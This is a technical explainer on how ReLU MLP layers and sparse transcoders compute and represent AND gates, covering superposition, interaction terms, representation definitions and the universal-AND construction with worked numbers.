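# AND gates in a single MLP layer and how sparse replacement layers represent them

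## MLP layers, features and transcoders

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token position. A stack of blocks updates these vectors. The attention part of each block moves information between positions, so the vector at one word comes to carry facts about earlier words. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, computing a result from the vector there and adding it back in. Attention also adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

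In its simplest form an MLP layer computes

y = W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + b)

Here x is the vector at one position and y is what the layer adds to it. W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Row i of W_in and column i of W_out together make up neuron i. The neuron takes the dot product of its row with x and adds its bias. If the result is positive, it multiplies its column by that result and adds it to y. The ReLU is the layer's only nonlinearity. Without it, the two matrices would reduce to one, and the effects of any two parts of the input would simply add. Current open language models mostly use gated neurons, which multiply two values computed separately from the input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes them for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The plain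 ReLU form is easier to reason about, and most of the theory of AND gates uses it.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word is a surname" or "this text is French", that the network represents as a direction in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out a linear picture in which the activation vector is the sum, over all features present, of each feature's direction times its strength. A neuron can then pick out a feature in one step if its input weights point along that feature's direction. The definition of a feature is still loose. The paper considers three versions and commits to none, and nobody has a list of the features in a real model to check against.

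A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. This lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a very small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

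The pentagon also illustrates a drawback of superposition. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is on at strength 1, a readout along a neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 even when the neighbour is absent. This false signal is called interference. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes it. But if the features on both sides of an absent one are on at strength 1, the false reading is 0.62, and the bias removes only half of it. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are on at once.

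Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, training somewhat favors features that line up with single neurons, and some features do. But a layer that responds to more features than it has neurons must have neurons that respond to more than one. Interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia family of open models for neurons that fire on a two-word phrase such as "social security" but not on either word in other contexts. For each of the 21 phrases they tried, they found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. On a much wider body of text, however, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Adding the activations of three neurons that each respond to "social security" separated the phrase almost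 perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data, which none of the three did alone. The team argues that phrases suit superposition unusually well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere by being present together. The study also describes middle-layer neurons that seem far more specific, firing almost only on French text or on Go code, though Gurnee and colleagues warn that ruling out a rare second trigger is extremely hard.

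### The transcoder

Polysemantic neurons make an awkward vocabulary for describing what a layer does, and a transcoder is an attempt at a better one. It is a second, much wider network that learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the MLP layer's input, with only a few of its hidden units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it this form:

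z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec · z + b_dec

A transcoder has the same formula as an MLP layer, with different matrices. Each hidden unit is called a latent. It reads from the input along its encoder direction (its row of W_enc) and adds its decoder direction (its column of W_dec) to the output, scaled by its activation. Many papers also call these units "features", but this report uses "feature" only for what the original network represents, since a latent may not match one of those features.

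Training minimises a sum of two terms:

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real layer's output and the prediction. The second penalizes latent activity, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, has 10,240 neurons in each MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open transcoders for one of its later layers, each with about 262,000 latents, and measured L0 values of 47 and 154. Between a quarter and a third of those latents never fired on their test text.

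The penalty in this formula grows with the size of each activation, so it also pushes every activation to be smaller, a known fault that the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists as shrinkage. Later transcoders mostly change the activation function, the penalty or both. JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise gives zero. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at k or just under and makes a penalty unnecessary. The JumpReLU transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) use a penalty built on the tanh function, which levels off near 1. The penalty is then about the same for any latent that is clearly on, however strongly it fires, so the total comes close to counting active latents.

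The extra width makes a visible difference on two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common phrases and, for each one, picked the single unit in the first six layers that best detected it. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, and for none with the model's own neurons. The result also depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, an open Alibaba model, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder whose training objective also scores smaller subsets of its latents and 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder, although the two detected the phrases about equally well.

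However, the same study found that in late layers of the Gemma 3 models, between 58% and 83% of latent firings come from latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. Researchers disagree about whether transcoders improve on the layer's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons with their weak activations set to zero did substantially worse than transcoders on every measure they tried. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, then added a learned linear correction to the neurons' output. The corrected neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately.

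### Why circuit tracing moved from autoencoders to transcoders

Before transcoders, the standard tool was the sparse autoencoder. It has the same architecture and nearly the same loss, but it reconstructs the activations it reads instead of predicting the MLP layer's output. This works well for finding what a vector contains. It is harder to use for tracing a circuit, a chain of internal steps that produces some behaviour, because a latent before the MLP layer affects a latent after it through thousands of neurons, and which neurons are active depends on the input. A researcher can measure the connection on one text and still not know whether it holds on the next. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one input. That result doesn't show whether Polish surnames always activate the later latent, or whether English surnames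 would too.

With transcoders on both layers the connection splits into two factors. The contribution of latent i in an earlier layer to latent j in a later one, at the same token, is

z_i(x) · (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the decoder direction of the first and e_j the encoder direction of the second. The bracket is a fixed number that depends only on the weights. If it is 0.5 and the first latent fires at strength 4, it adds 2 to what the second latent receives before its threshold. On another text the first latent may be silent, but the 0.5 is unchanged. The later latent's total input is a sum of such terms, plus others that arrive through attention and from the token itself, so a reader can list its causes. In practice the fixed weights are a noisy guide when taken alone. Ameisen and colleagues report that many of them connect latents with no sensible relation, and they work mostly with graphs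 for particular prompts.

Transcoder latents seem to be no harder to interpret than autoencoder latents. In a blind comparison on the same layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents interpretable, and 38 of 50 random autoencoder latents. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's decoder directions were closer to the true vectors, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the autoencoder's. Transcoders assume this kind of sparsity, so the result probably overstates somewhat how well they work in general.

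*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a risk that comes with using transcoders instead of autoencoders. An autoencoder describes what the activations contain, while using a transcoder also implies a claim about how the layer computes its output from its input. That claim can be false even when every latent is readable and the outputs match. Olah thinks the transcoder's computation can differ from the layer's only to a limited extent, because the transcoder has a single nonlinear step between the real input and the real output. But an AND gate fits inside a single nonlinear step, so a transcoder could still compute one differently from the layer.

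### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The transcoders described so far are per-layer, meaning that each MLP layer has its own transcoder, which predicts only that layer's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a set of these to trace circuits in Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. It has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. The prediction for layer ℓ is then a sum over the latents of all layers up to and including ℓ.

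Ameisen and colleagues built cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest one for the research model had 10 million latents and an average L0 of 88, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million latents and an average L0 of 235. When the team traced the same prompt, an analogy about capital cities, with both kinds of transcoder, the average path from input token to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In one example, a per-layer graph had a chain of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version combined into latents at the first layer. The team acknowledges that the original network may really have taken those seven steps. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a short research post, reports that in a toy Boolean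 network with a known circuit, the sparsity penalty led the cross-layer transcoder to rewrite several steps as one. A per-layer transcoder is better suited to studying what a single layer computes, because everything it writes must come from that layer's own input.

### A two-word name

When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it should have "basketball" available once it has read the surname. Attention has already copied the first name forward, so at the position of "Jordan" the MLP input holds two features, "the previous word is Michael" and "this word is Jordan". The layer has to write "basketball" when both are present but not when only one is. It can't do this by adding up a separate contribution from each word. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, who studied how a language model recalls athletes' sports, point out that any sum that assigns basketball to both Michael Jordan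 and Tim Duncan must also assign it, at least in part, to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The layer therefore has to compute an AND of the two words, which a single ReLU neuron with a suitable bias can do.

A single-layer lookup is a simplification that keeps the difficulty but leaves out complications. In the model studied, the lookup was spread over five MLP layers. For the neurons that most directly wrote out the sport, a median of only about 23% of the AND-like part of their response came from their own nonlinearity, and the rest came from earlier layers.

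A transcoder trained on that layer can represent the pair "Michael" and "Jordan" with a single latent. Its encoder reads both words, its threshold is high enough that only the two together activate it, and its decoder writes "basketball". The transcoder can instead use several latents that each fire for many names, and whose outputs add up to "basketball" for Michael Jordan and roughly cancel for other combinations. In that case, none of the latents means "Michael Jordan". The transcoder can also get the gate wrong, for example by using one latent for "Michael" and one for "Jordan" that each write half of the output, so that it also writes half of the output for Michael Smith.

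## What it takes for a ReLU layer to compute an AND

The argument about Michael Jordan doesn't depend on names. No linear map can compute the AND of two features, whatever the features are. Let a be 1 when the first feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b do the same for the second. A linear map with a constant added, known as an affine map, has the form

f(a, b) = u·a + v·b + c

where u, v and c are fixed. On the four possible inputs it gives f(0,0) = c, f(1,0) = u + c, f(0,1) = v + c and f(1,1) = u + v + c. The values at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to u + v + 2c, and so do the values at (1,0) and (0,1). Every affine map therefore satisfies

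f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)

AND equals 1 on (1,1) and 0 on the other three inputs, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. AND therefore isn't affine. The proof also holds when u, v and c are vectors, as they are for a layer's output.

The affine map (a + b)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 on the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), so it differs from AND by exactly 1/4 on each. No affine map has a smaller worst-case error. Every affine map f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but for AND the two sides differ by 1, and four errors that are each smaller than 1/4 can't add up to 1.

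### The interaction term

Moving everything in the identity to one side gives a number that measures how far a function is from simple addition, the interaction term:

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The quantity I is the effect of adding b when a is present minus its effect when a is absent. For an affine map, the two effects are equal, so I is 0. For AND, I is 1.

Any function of two present-or-absent features, affine or not, splits in exactly one way into a constant, a separate contribution from each feature, and I times the AND:

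f(a, b) = f(0,0) + [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]·a + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]·b + I·AND(a, b)

A layer computes a gate on two features if, with the rest of the input held fixed, the interaction term of its output is not zero. Suppose the layer's output along the "basketball" direction is 0.1 with neither name present, 0.3 with only "Michael", 0.4 with only "Jordan" and 2.6 with both. If the two effects simply added, the output with both names would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the interaction term is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.0. The gate is a pure AND when neither feature has any effect alone.

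A ReLU neuron contributes to the interaction term only if its input is positive in some of the four cases and negative in others. Otherwise it is either off in all four or linear across them. For a neuron ReLU(a + b − t), the interaction term is 0 when the threshold t is 0, rises to 1 at t = 1, and falls back to 0 at t = 2. At t = 0.5 the neuron outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which equals 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5(a AND b). The interaction terms of separate neurons add up in the layer's output, so they can cancel.

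### One neuron as an AND gate

The threshold with the largest interaction gives the standard AND neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1). Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from this neuron in their theory of how layers compute many gates at once. Its truth table, next to those of some related functions, is:

| Function | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Interaction term |
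|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a + b − 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) = AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR (exactly one present) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The ReLU changes only one entry, turning the −1 at (0,0) into 0. The whole gate comes from that one change.

The table assumes that each feature is either fully present or absent. Features in a real network can vary in strength, and the neuron responds only to their sum. An input of (2,0), with one feature at double strength and the other missing, gives 1, the same output as (1,1). An input of (0.6, 0.6) gives 0.2, (0.5, 0.5) gives 0, and (2,2) gives 3. Changing the weights doesn't help much, because any neuron with equal weights on the two features gives the same output for (2,0) and (1,1).

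In *Towards Fast and Understandable Computations*, Alvarez, Urenda and colleagues (2021) use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to study "and" for input strengths between 0 and 1. They require an "and" to treat its two inputs alike, to return 0 when either input is 0, and to return the other input when one of them is 1. They prove that the AND neuron, max(0, a + b − 1), is the only function meeting these requirements that a single neuron can compute, and that its activation function must be a ReLU or equivalent to one. When b = 1 the neuron has to pass a through unchanged, and when b = 0 it has to output 0, so its activation function needs a flat stretch followed by a straight slope.

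The minimum, min(a, b), is another function that meets their conditions. It gives 0.6 on (0.6, 0.6), and beyond the 0-to-1 range it gives 0 on (2,0), as one would want. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, writes the larger of two numbers as a sum of three ReLU neurons, and flipping the signs gives the smaller:

min(a, b) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) − ReLU(a − b)

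If strengths are never negative, the middle term is always zero and two neurons are enough. A layer can therefore compute a better graded AND by using more neurons. The two versions agree on inputs of exactly 0 and 1, so a test that uses only full-strength features can't distinguish them.

If the neuron also receives a third feature c with weight 1, it computes ReLU(a + b + c − 1) and outputs 1 when any two of the three features are present, so its output can't distinguish a and c from a and b. Weaker interference also causes errors. When a is present and b is absent, the neuron's input is exactly at the threshold, so a false signal of 0.3 from an overlapping feature produces an output of 0.3. A steeper neuron, ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), still outputs 0 for false signals up to 0.5 when only one feature is present. But it doubles any error when both are present, so a shortfall of 0.3 cuts the output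 from 1 to 0.4. Giving each pair its own neuron avoids unwanted third features but takes many neurons. A layer can also share neurons between pairs and average out the errors.

### What resembles an AND

A sum is easy to mistake for an AND gate. The sum a + b is largest when both features are present, so the inputs that produce the strongest output will mostly contain both, but its interaction term is zero. A transcoder that writes half of the "basketball" output for each name computes only such a sum. A neuron in a later layer could apply a threshold to the sum and fire only when both names are present, but then the gate is in the later layer.

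Correlated features can also make a neuron look like an AND gate. Suppose "Los" comes before 990 of every 1,000 occurrences of "Angeles". If a neuron reads only the word "Angeles", 99% of its firings will be on the full name, and someone looking through its examples would probably call it a detector for the pair. Its output is the same with and without "Los", so it has no interaction term, but only the ten exceptions or a constructed input can show this. If one of the four combinations (both words, either word alone, or neither) never occurs, the interaction term can't be determined from the data. Gurnee and colleagues had to compare each phrase with its two words in other contexts for the same reason.

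OR and XOR are real gates, and each differs from AND only by terms that add:

OR = a + b − AND

XOR = a + b − 2·AND

One AND neuron is therefore enough for a later component to read OR or XOR linearly, because the residual stream carries a and b past the layer unchanged. Likewise, a layer that computes OR has computed AND up to linear terms, so the more basic question is whether the layer computes any interaction term. Errors grow in the conversion, so if the readings of a, b and AND are each within ε of the truth, the reading of XOR is only guaranteed to be within 4ε.

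A linear classifier, which applies a cutoff to an affine score, can compute AND but not XOR. For AND, the score a + b with a cutoff of 1.5 works without any gate. No affine score works for XOR, because (1,0) and (0,1) would both have to score above the cutoff and (0,0) and (1,1) below it, but the two pairs have the same total score. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard textbook solution, a hidden layer of two threshold units. In a transformer, one ReLU neuron is enough because the residual stream also carries the inputs past the MLP layer.

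A probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sam Marks that probes can detect XORs of arbitrary concepts in language models. An XOR probe would fail if the activations held only the two concepts, each as its own direction, so its success suggests an earlier nonlinear step. A successful AND probe is not evidence of such a step, because a linear classifier can compute an AND from those two directions alone.

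### Three meanings of "represented"

Hänni and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a layer's activations can represent an AND. Let h(x) be the activation vector on input x, let f(x) be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and let r be a read-off vector, the direction along which a later component reads.

A feature is *linearly separable* if some r gives a higher reading on every input that has the feature than on any input that lacks it:

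r·h(x₀) < r·h(x₁) whenever f(x₀) = 0 and f(x₁) = 1

A feature is *ε-linearly represented* if some r, with a constant allowed, gives a reading within ε of the true value on every allowed input:

|r·h(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x

A set of features is *ReLU-linearly represented* if a ReLU applied to the readings recovers the whole set with a small average error. If F(x) lists the features and R has one read-off vector per row, the condition is

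average over x of ‖F(x) − ReLU(R·h(x))‖ < ε

Hänni and colleagues trace the ReLU version to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where the ReLU removes negative interference.

The definitions differ on whether an activation vector containing only a and b, before any MLP layer has acted on it, already represents their AND. The AND is separable by a + b. If the readout can include a bias, the AND is also ReLU-linearly represented with no error, because the readout ReLU(a + b − 1) computes it. Under the ε definition, any affine readout of the AND has an error of at least 1/4. So a layer has to compute the AND only under the ε definition, with ε at 1/4 or less.

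The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that any error below 1/2 gives the right answer after rounding. An error of 1/4 is therefore small enough for a single gate, but not when a later component adds several gates together. Suppose the component counts how many of the statements "a and b" and "c and d" are true. The affine approximations add up to (a + b + c + d)/2 − 1/2, which is 1/2 whenever exactly two of the four features are present. The correct count is 1 if those two are a and b but 0 if they are a and c, even though the approximation gives 1/2 in both cases.

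Because the ReLU version averages error over inputs, a readout can have a low error without ever detecting the AND. If two features occur together on one input in 10,000, a readout that always gives zero has an average error of 0.0001 for their AND, though it is wrong on every input where both occur. The ε definition excludes this readout because the bound must hold on every input.

### Why separability is not enough

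Hänni and colleagues state a theorem that linearly separable features can't, in general, serve as inputs to further gates. There are two linearly separable features whose AND and OR no MLP layer, however wide, can make linearly separable.

Hänni and colleagues give an example where the inputs (x₁, x₂) form a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. One feature is present when x₁ > 0 and the other when x₂ > 0. Each feature is separable by the sign of its own coordinate, but inputs with and without it can be arbitrarily close together. The AND is 1 at (0.001, 1) and 0 at (0, 1). The weights of an MLP layer limit how steeply its output can change, and the paper argues that separating the AND would require the output to change arbitrarily steeply.

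The argument is too weak to prove the theorem. It shows that no layer can give a reading of the AND accurate to within ε for any ε below 1/2, because the reading would have to jump by at least 1 − 2ε over an arbitrarily short distance. Separability does not require such a jump. The function min(x₁, x₂) is above zero exactly when both coordinates are, and three ReLU neurons compute it, so the AND in this example is separable after one layer.

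The theorem holds for a slightly different example. Let the second feature be present when x₂ ≥ 0, while the first is still present only when x₁ > 0. Suppose some continuous score ranks every input with both features above every input missing at least one. Each point with x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 lacks the first feature but is arbitrarily close to inputs with both, so by continuity it must have the highest score of any input missing a feature. Each point with x₁ > 0 and x₂ = 0 has both features but is arbitrarily close to inputs that lack the second, so it must have the lowest score of any input with both. These two sets of points meet at the origin, so by continuity the two scores must be equal, which contradicts the ranking. Every MLP layer's output is continuous, so no layer can produce such a score. A similar argument covers OR.

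The rescued example depends on which points lie exactly on a boundary, which is unlikely to matter in a language model. The lack of a margin matters more, because without one a layer can at best produce a gate whose output barely differs between "both" and "not both", and interference in the next layer would swamp that difference.

The ε definition avoids the problem by requiring readings to lie within ε of 0 or within ε of 1, which leaves a gap of at least 1 − 2ε between the two groups. Hänni and colleagues prove that the AND of two such features is again ε′-linearly represented after a two-neuron layer, for some ε′. Their proof sketch doesn't make ε′ small, and it couldn't with the two neurons it uses, because each reads a single feature. With perfect readings, the layer therefore just outputs a and b again, and the best achievable error is 1/4.

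The AND neuron does better. If r_a and r_b read the two features to within ε, then

ReLU(r_a·h + r_b·h − 1)

is within 2ε of the AND, because the two reading errors add and a ReLU never enlarges an error. Three neurons that compute the minimum of the two readings keep the error at ε. For ε below 1/4, two neurons can remove it completely:

[ReLU(p − 1 − 2ε) − ReLU(p − 2 + 2ε)] / (1 − 4ε), where p = r_a·h + r_b·h

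With at most one feature present, p is below 1 + 2ε and both neurons are off. With both present, p is above 2 − 2ε and the neurons' outputs differ by exactly 1 − 4ε, so dividing the difference by 1 − 4ε gives 1. This division multiplies the difference by about 1.7 at ε = 0.1 and by 25 at ε = 0.24. The gate gets steeper as the margin shrinks, and this construction fails at ε = 1/4.

The size of ε depends on how the features overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the same within-ε condition for features of any strength between −1 and 1. They use separate directions for writing features and reading them, much as a transcoder has separate decoder and encoder directions. A read-off vector doesn't have to point along its own feature's direction, but it must be nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features. If ten features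 are present and each adds at most 0.01 to another's reading, ε is 0.1, small enough for the two-neuron gate.

Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed for this kind of linear recovery grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features present at once, while the number needed by a nonlinear decoder grows only roughly in proportion. They also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to the probe barely increases how many features fit, so the ReLU readout has little advantage for storage even though it can compute an AND by itself.

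Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for gates covers only features that are fully present or absent. The two-neuron gate still outputs 1 on (2, 0), and it outputs 0.5 on (1, 0.5).

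## Computing the AND of every pair with few neurons

Giving each pair of m features its own AND neuron takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 features and about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million. Hänni and colleagues call computing all these gates at once the universal AND, or U-AND. They show that one ReLU layer can do it with far fewer neurons if few features are present at a time.

The input is a list of m features, each 0 or 1. It is s-sparse, meaning at most s features are 1, and s stays fixed as m grows. A layer of d neurons solves the task if every pairwise AND is ε-linearly represented in the neurons' activations, meaning a linear readout recovers each AND to within ε. In the basic version, each feature has its own input coordinate, so a neuron can read one feature without interference from the others.

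Probably no real layer has to compute the AND of every pair, but a layer that solves U-AND makes the AND of any particular pair available to later components. The solution is also a clear example of gates sharing neurons.

### Neurons that read random subsets

A random draw decides which features each neuron reads. For every neuron and every feature, independently, the weight is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Every bias is −1. A neuron that reads the features in a set S therefore outputs

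ReLU(number of features in S that are present − 1)

If S contained only two features, this would be the standard AND neuron. With a hundred features in S, it outputs 1 when any two of them are present and 2 when any three are.

The information about which features are present lies in the combination of neurons that fire. To read the AND of a and b, take the N neurons that happen to read both and average their activations:

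reading(a, b) = (1/N) · (sum of the activations of the N neurons that read both a and b)

If a and b are the only features present, each of these neurons outputs exactly 1, so their average is 1. If a and c are present instead, only the neurons that also read c fire. These are about a fraction p of the group, so the average is about p instead of 0.

An MLP layer can do this averaging with its output weights. For the "Michael Jordan" gate, each of the N neurons that read both names writes 1/N of the "basketball" direction. Each neuron also reads many other pairs, so its column of W_out is a sum of many such contributions.

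A pair has about p²d neurons to average over, so if p is too small, some pairs have none. But p can't be large either, because it is also the size of the false signal from one unrelated feature.

### The error, case by case

Suppose that s features are present, and consider only the N neurons that read both a and b.

- **Both a and b are present.** Together they add 2 to each neuron's input and the bias subtracts 1. Each neuron outputs 1 plus the number of other present features that it reads. There are s − 2 of those, and a neuron reads each with probability p, so the reading is about 1 + (s − 2)p.
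- **Only one of them is present.** Its contribution cancels the bias, and each neuron outputs the number of other present features that it reads. The reading should be 0 and is about (s − 1)p.
- **Neither is present.** A neuron fires only if it reads at least two of the s present features. The reading is at most about s(s − 1)p²/2.

The reading is never too low, because other features can only add to it. The largest error is about s·p and occurs when at least one of the two features is present. Hänni and colleagues say their proof sketch has three cases but write out two, "a or b" and neither feature.

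They set p = log²m/√d. Each pair then has about p²d = log⁴m neurons at any width, and the largest error is about s·log²m/√d, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. Halving the error means halving p, which takes four times as many neurons to keep the same number per pair, so the width needed for error ε grows as 1/ε². Their theorem gives a width on the order of log⁸m/ε², which grows only as a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows as m². For fixed s, the error bounds in their sketch would allow a smaller width, on the order of log⁴m/ε².

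These are averages over the random draw, but the theorem must hold for every pair, which is why the logarithms are included. With 1,000 features and an average of ten neurons per pair, a given pair has no neuron with probability about e⁻¹⁰, so about 23 of the 499,500 pairs would have none. With 100 neurons per pair, the probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. When the expected count is a large enough power of log m, the chance of a bad count falls faster than any power of m, while the number of pairs and triples to check grows only as a fixed power of m. A random draw then almost certainly works for all of them, so at least one suitable set of weights exists.

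### A worked example

With m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron reads about 100 features, and therefore about 5,000 pairs. About 100 neurons, usually between 80 and 120, read both features in any given pair. The layer has one neuron for every 50 gates.

The table gives the average reading for one pair in each of the three cases, and the number of neurons that fire in the whole layer.

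| Features present | Reading, both members present | Reading, one member present | Reading, neither present | Neurons firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 280 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 815 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 2,640 |

The scheme works well on average when two features are present. For a given pair, the false signal is 0.1 when one member is present with an unrelated feature, and 0.01 when two unrelated features are present.

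This method fails when ten features are present. If only one of a and b is among them, each of the pair's neurons takes input from 0.9 of the other nine features on average, so the reading is about 0.9. This is almost the same as the reading of 1.0 when a and b are the only features present, so a later component can't use a reading near 1 to distinguish the two cases.

Averaging over more neurons at the same p doesn't remove this error, because every neuron in the set picks up 0.9 of an unrelated feature on average. It only narrows the spread around that average. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) estimates the variance of the reading at about s·p(1 − p)/(d·p²), which gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.09 for ten features in this example. Lowering the average requires a smaller p. To limit the false signal to 0.1 with ten features present, p has to be about 1/90, and keeping 100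 neurons per pair then takes 810,000 neurons. One neuron per pair would take 499,500 and make no errors.

The affine map (a + b)/2 − 1/4 approximates the AND of a and b without an MLP layer, and its error is at most 1/4 however many other features are present. The plain average is more accurate only while (s − 1)p is below 1/4, which here means at most three features present. Subtracting a constant from the average splits the error between the "present" and "absent" cases, which halves the maximum error and extends the range to five features.

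Even this is slightly generous, because ε-linear representation is defined by the error on the worst input, while the table gives averages. When a and c are present, the false signal for the pair (a, b) is the fraction of the pair's neurons that also read c. This fraction averages 0.1 but varies with the random draw. Across the roughly 500 million choices of a pair and a third feature, the largest false signal is about a third, by a binomial estimate.

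When two features are present, about 100 neurons fire in this layer, compared with one in a layer that has a neuron for each pair. Ten features form 45 pairs and make about 2,640 neurons fire, over a quarter of the layer. No neuron corresponds to a single gate, which makes the layer awkward to represent with a replacement that must use few active units.

### How large m has to be

The theorem is asymptotic (it describes what happens as m grows without limit), and the numbers at realistic sizes look very different. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates that for a million features, the main factor, log₂⁸ m, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, which is 20 times fewer neurons than pairs. But the width also includes a factor of 1/ε². For an error of 0.1, this multiplies the width by 100, to about five times the number of pairs. For comparison, each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240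 neurons.

The formula is worse at smaller sizes. For 1,000 features, log₂⁸m is nearly 10⁸, about 200 times the number of pairs. If the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1, the formula drops below one neuron per pair at a little over 100,000 features, or at about three million for an error of 0.1. The recipe for p also works poorly at small sizes. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, log₂²m/√d is 0.99, so each neuron would read nearly every feature. The worked example therefore uses p = 0.1 instead.

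This is partly because the proof uses high powers of log m to make every bound easy to prove. With log⁴m in place of log⁸m, the factor for a million features falls from 2.5 × 10¹⁰ to about 160,000. The worked example also needs 50 times fewer neurons than there are pairs, as long as only two or three features are present and an average error of 0.1 or 0.2 is acceptable. So the theorem is good evidence that gates can share neurons, but it gives little indication of how many gates a layer of a given size can hold.

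According to the survey, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It relies on hand-designed readouts and does not guarantee that training would find the weights or that a probe fitted to limited data would find the readouts. When Newgas trained networks on a version of this task with 100 features, 1,000 neurons and three features present, the networks instead learned a dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

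### ANDs of three or more features

The same idea extends to the AND of n features. Hänni and colleagues change the bias from −1 to −(n − 1), so that a neuron fires only when at least n of its features are present, and the readout averages the neurons that read all n features in the AND. A neuron reads n given features with probability pⁿ, which is much smaller than p², so the connections have to be denser. Setting p = log²m/d^(1/n) leaves about log²ⁿm neurons for each set of n features.

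The denser connections make the false signals larger. If n − 1 members of the group are present along with one unrelated feature, the neurons that also read the unrelated feature count n present features and fire, so the reading is again about p. With 10,000 neurons, 100 of which read all three features of any given group, p has to be about 0.22. Bringing it back to 0.1 takes 100,000 neurons, still far fewer than the roughly 166 million groups of three that 1,000 features form.

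Hänni and colleagues state the width for n-way ANDs as n/ε², up to powers of log m. The design in their sketch doesn't reach this for n above 2, because keeping the false signal p at ε with enough neurons for each group takes a width of about 1/εⁿ. The width still grows only polylogarithmically with m.

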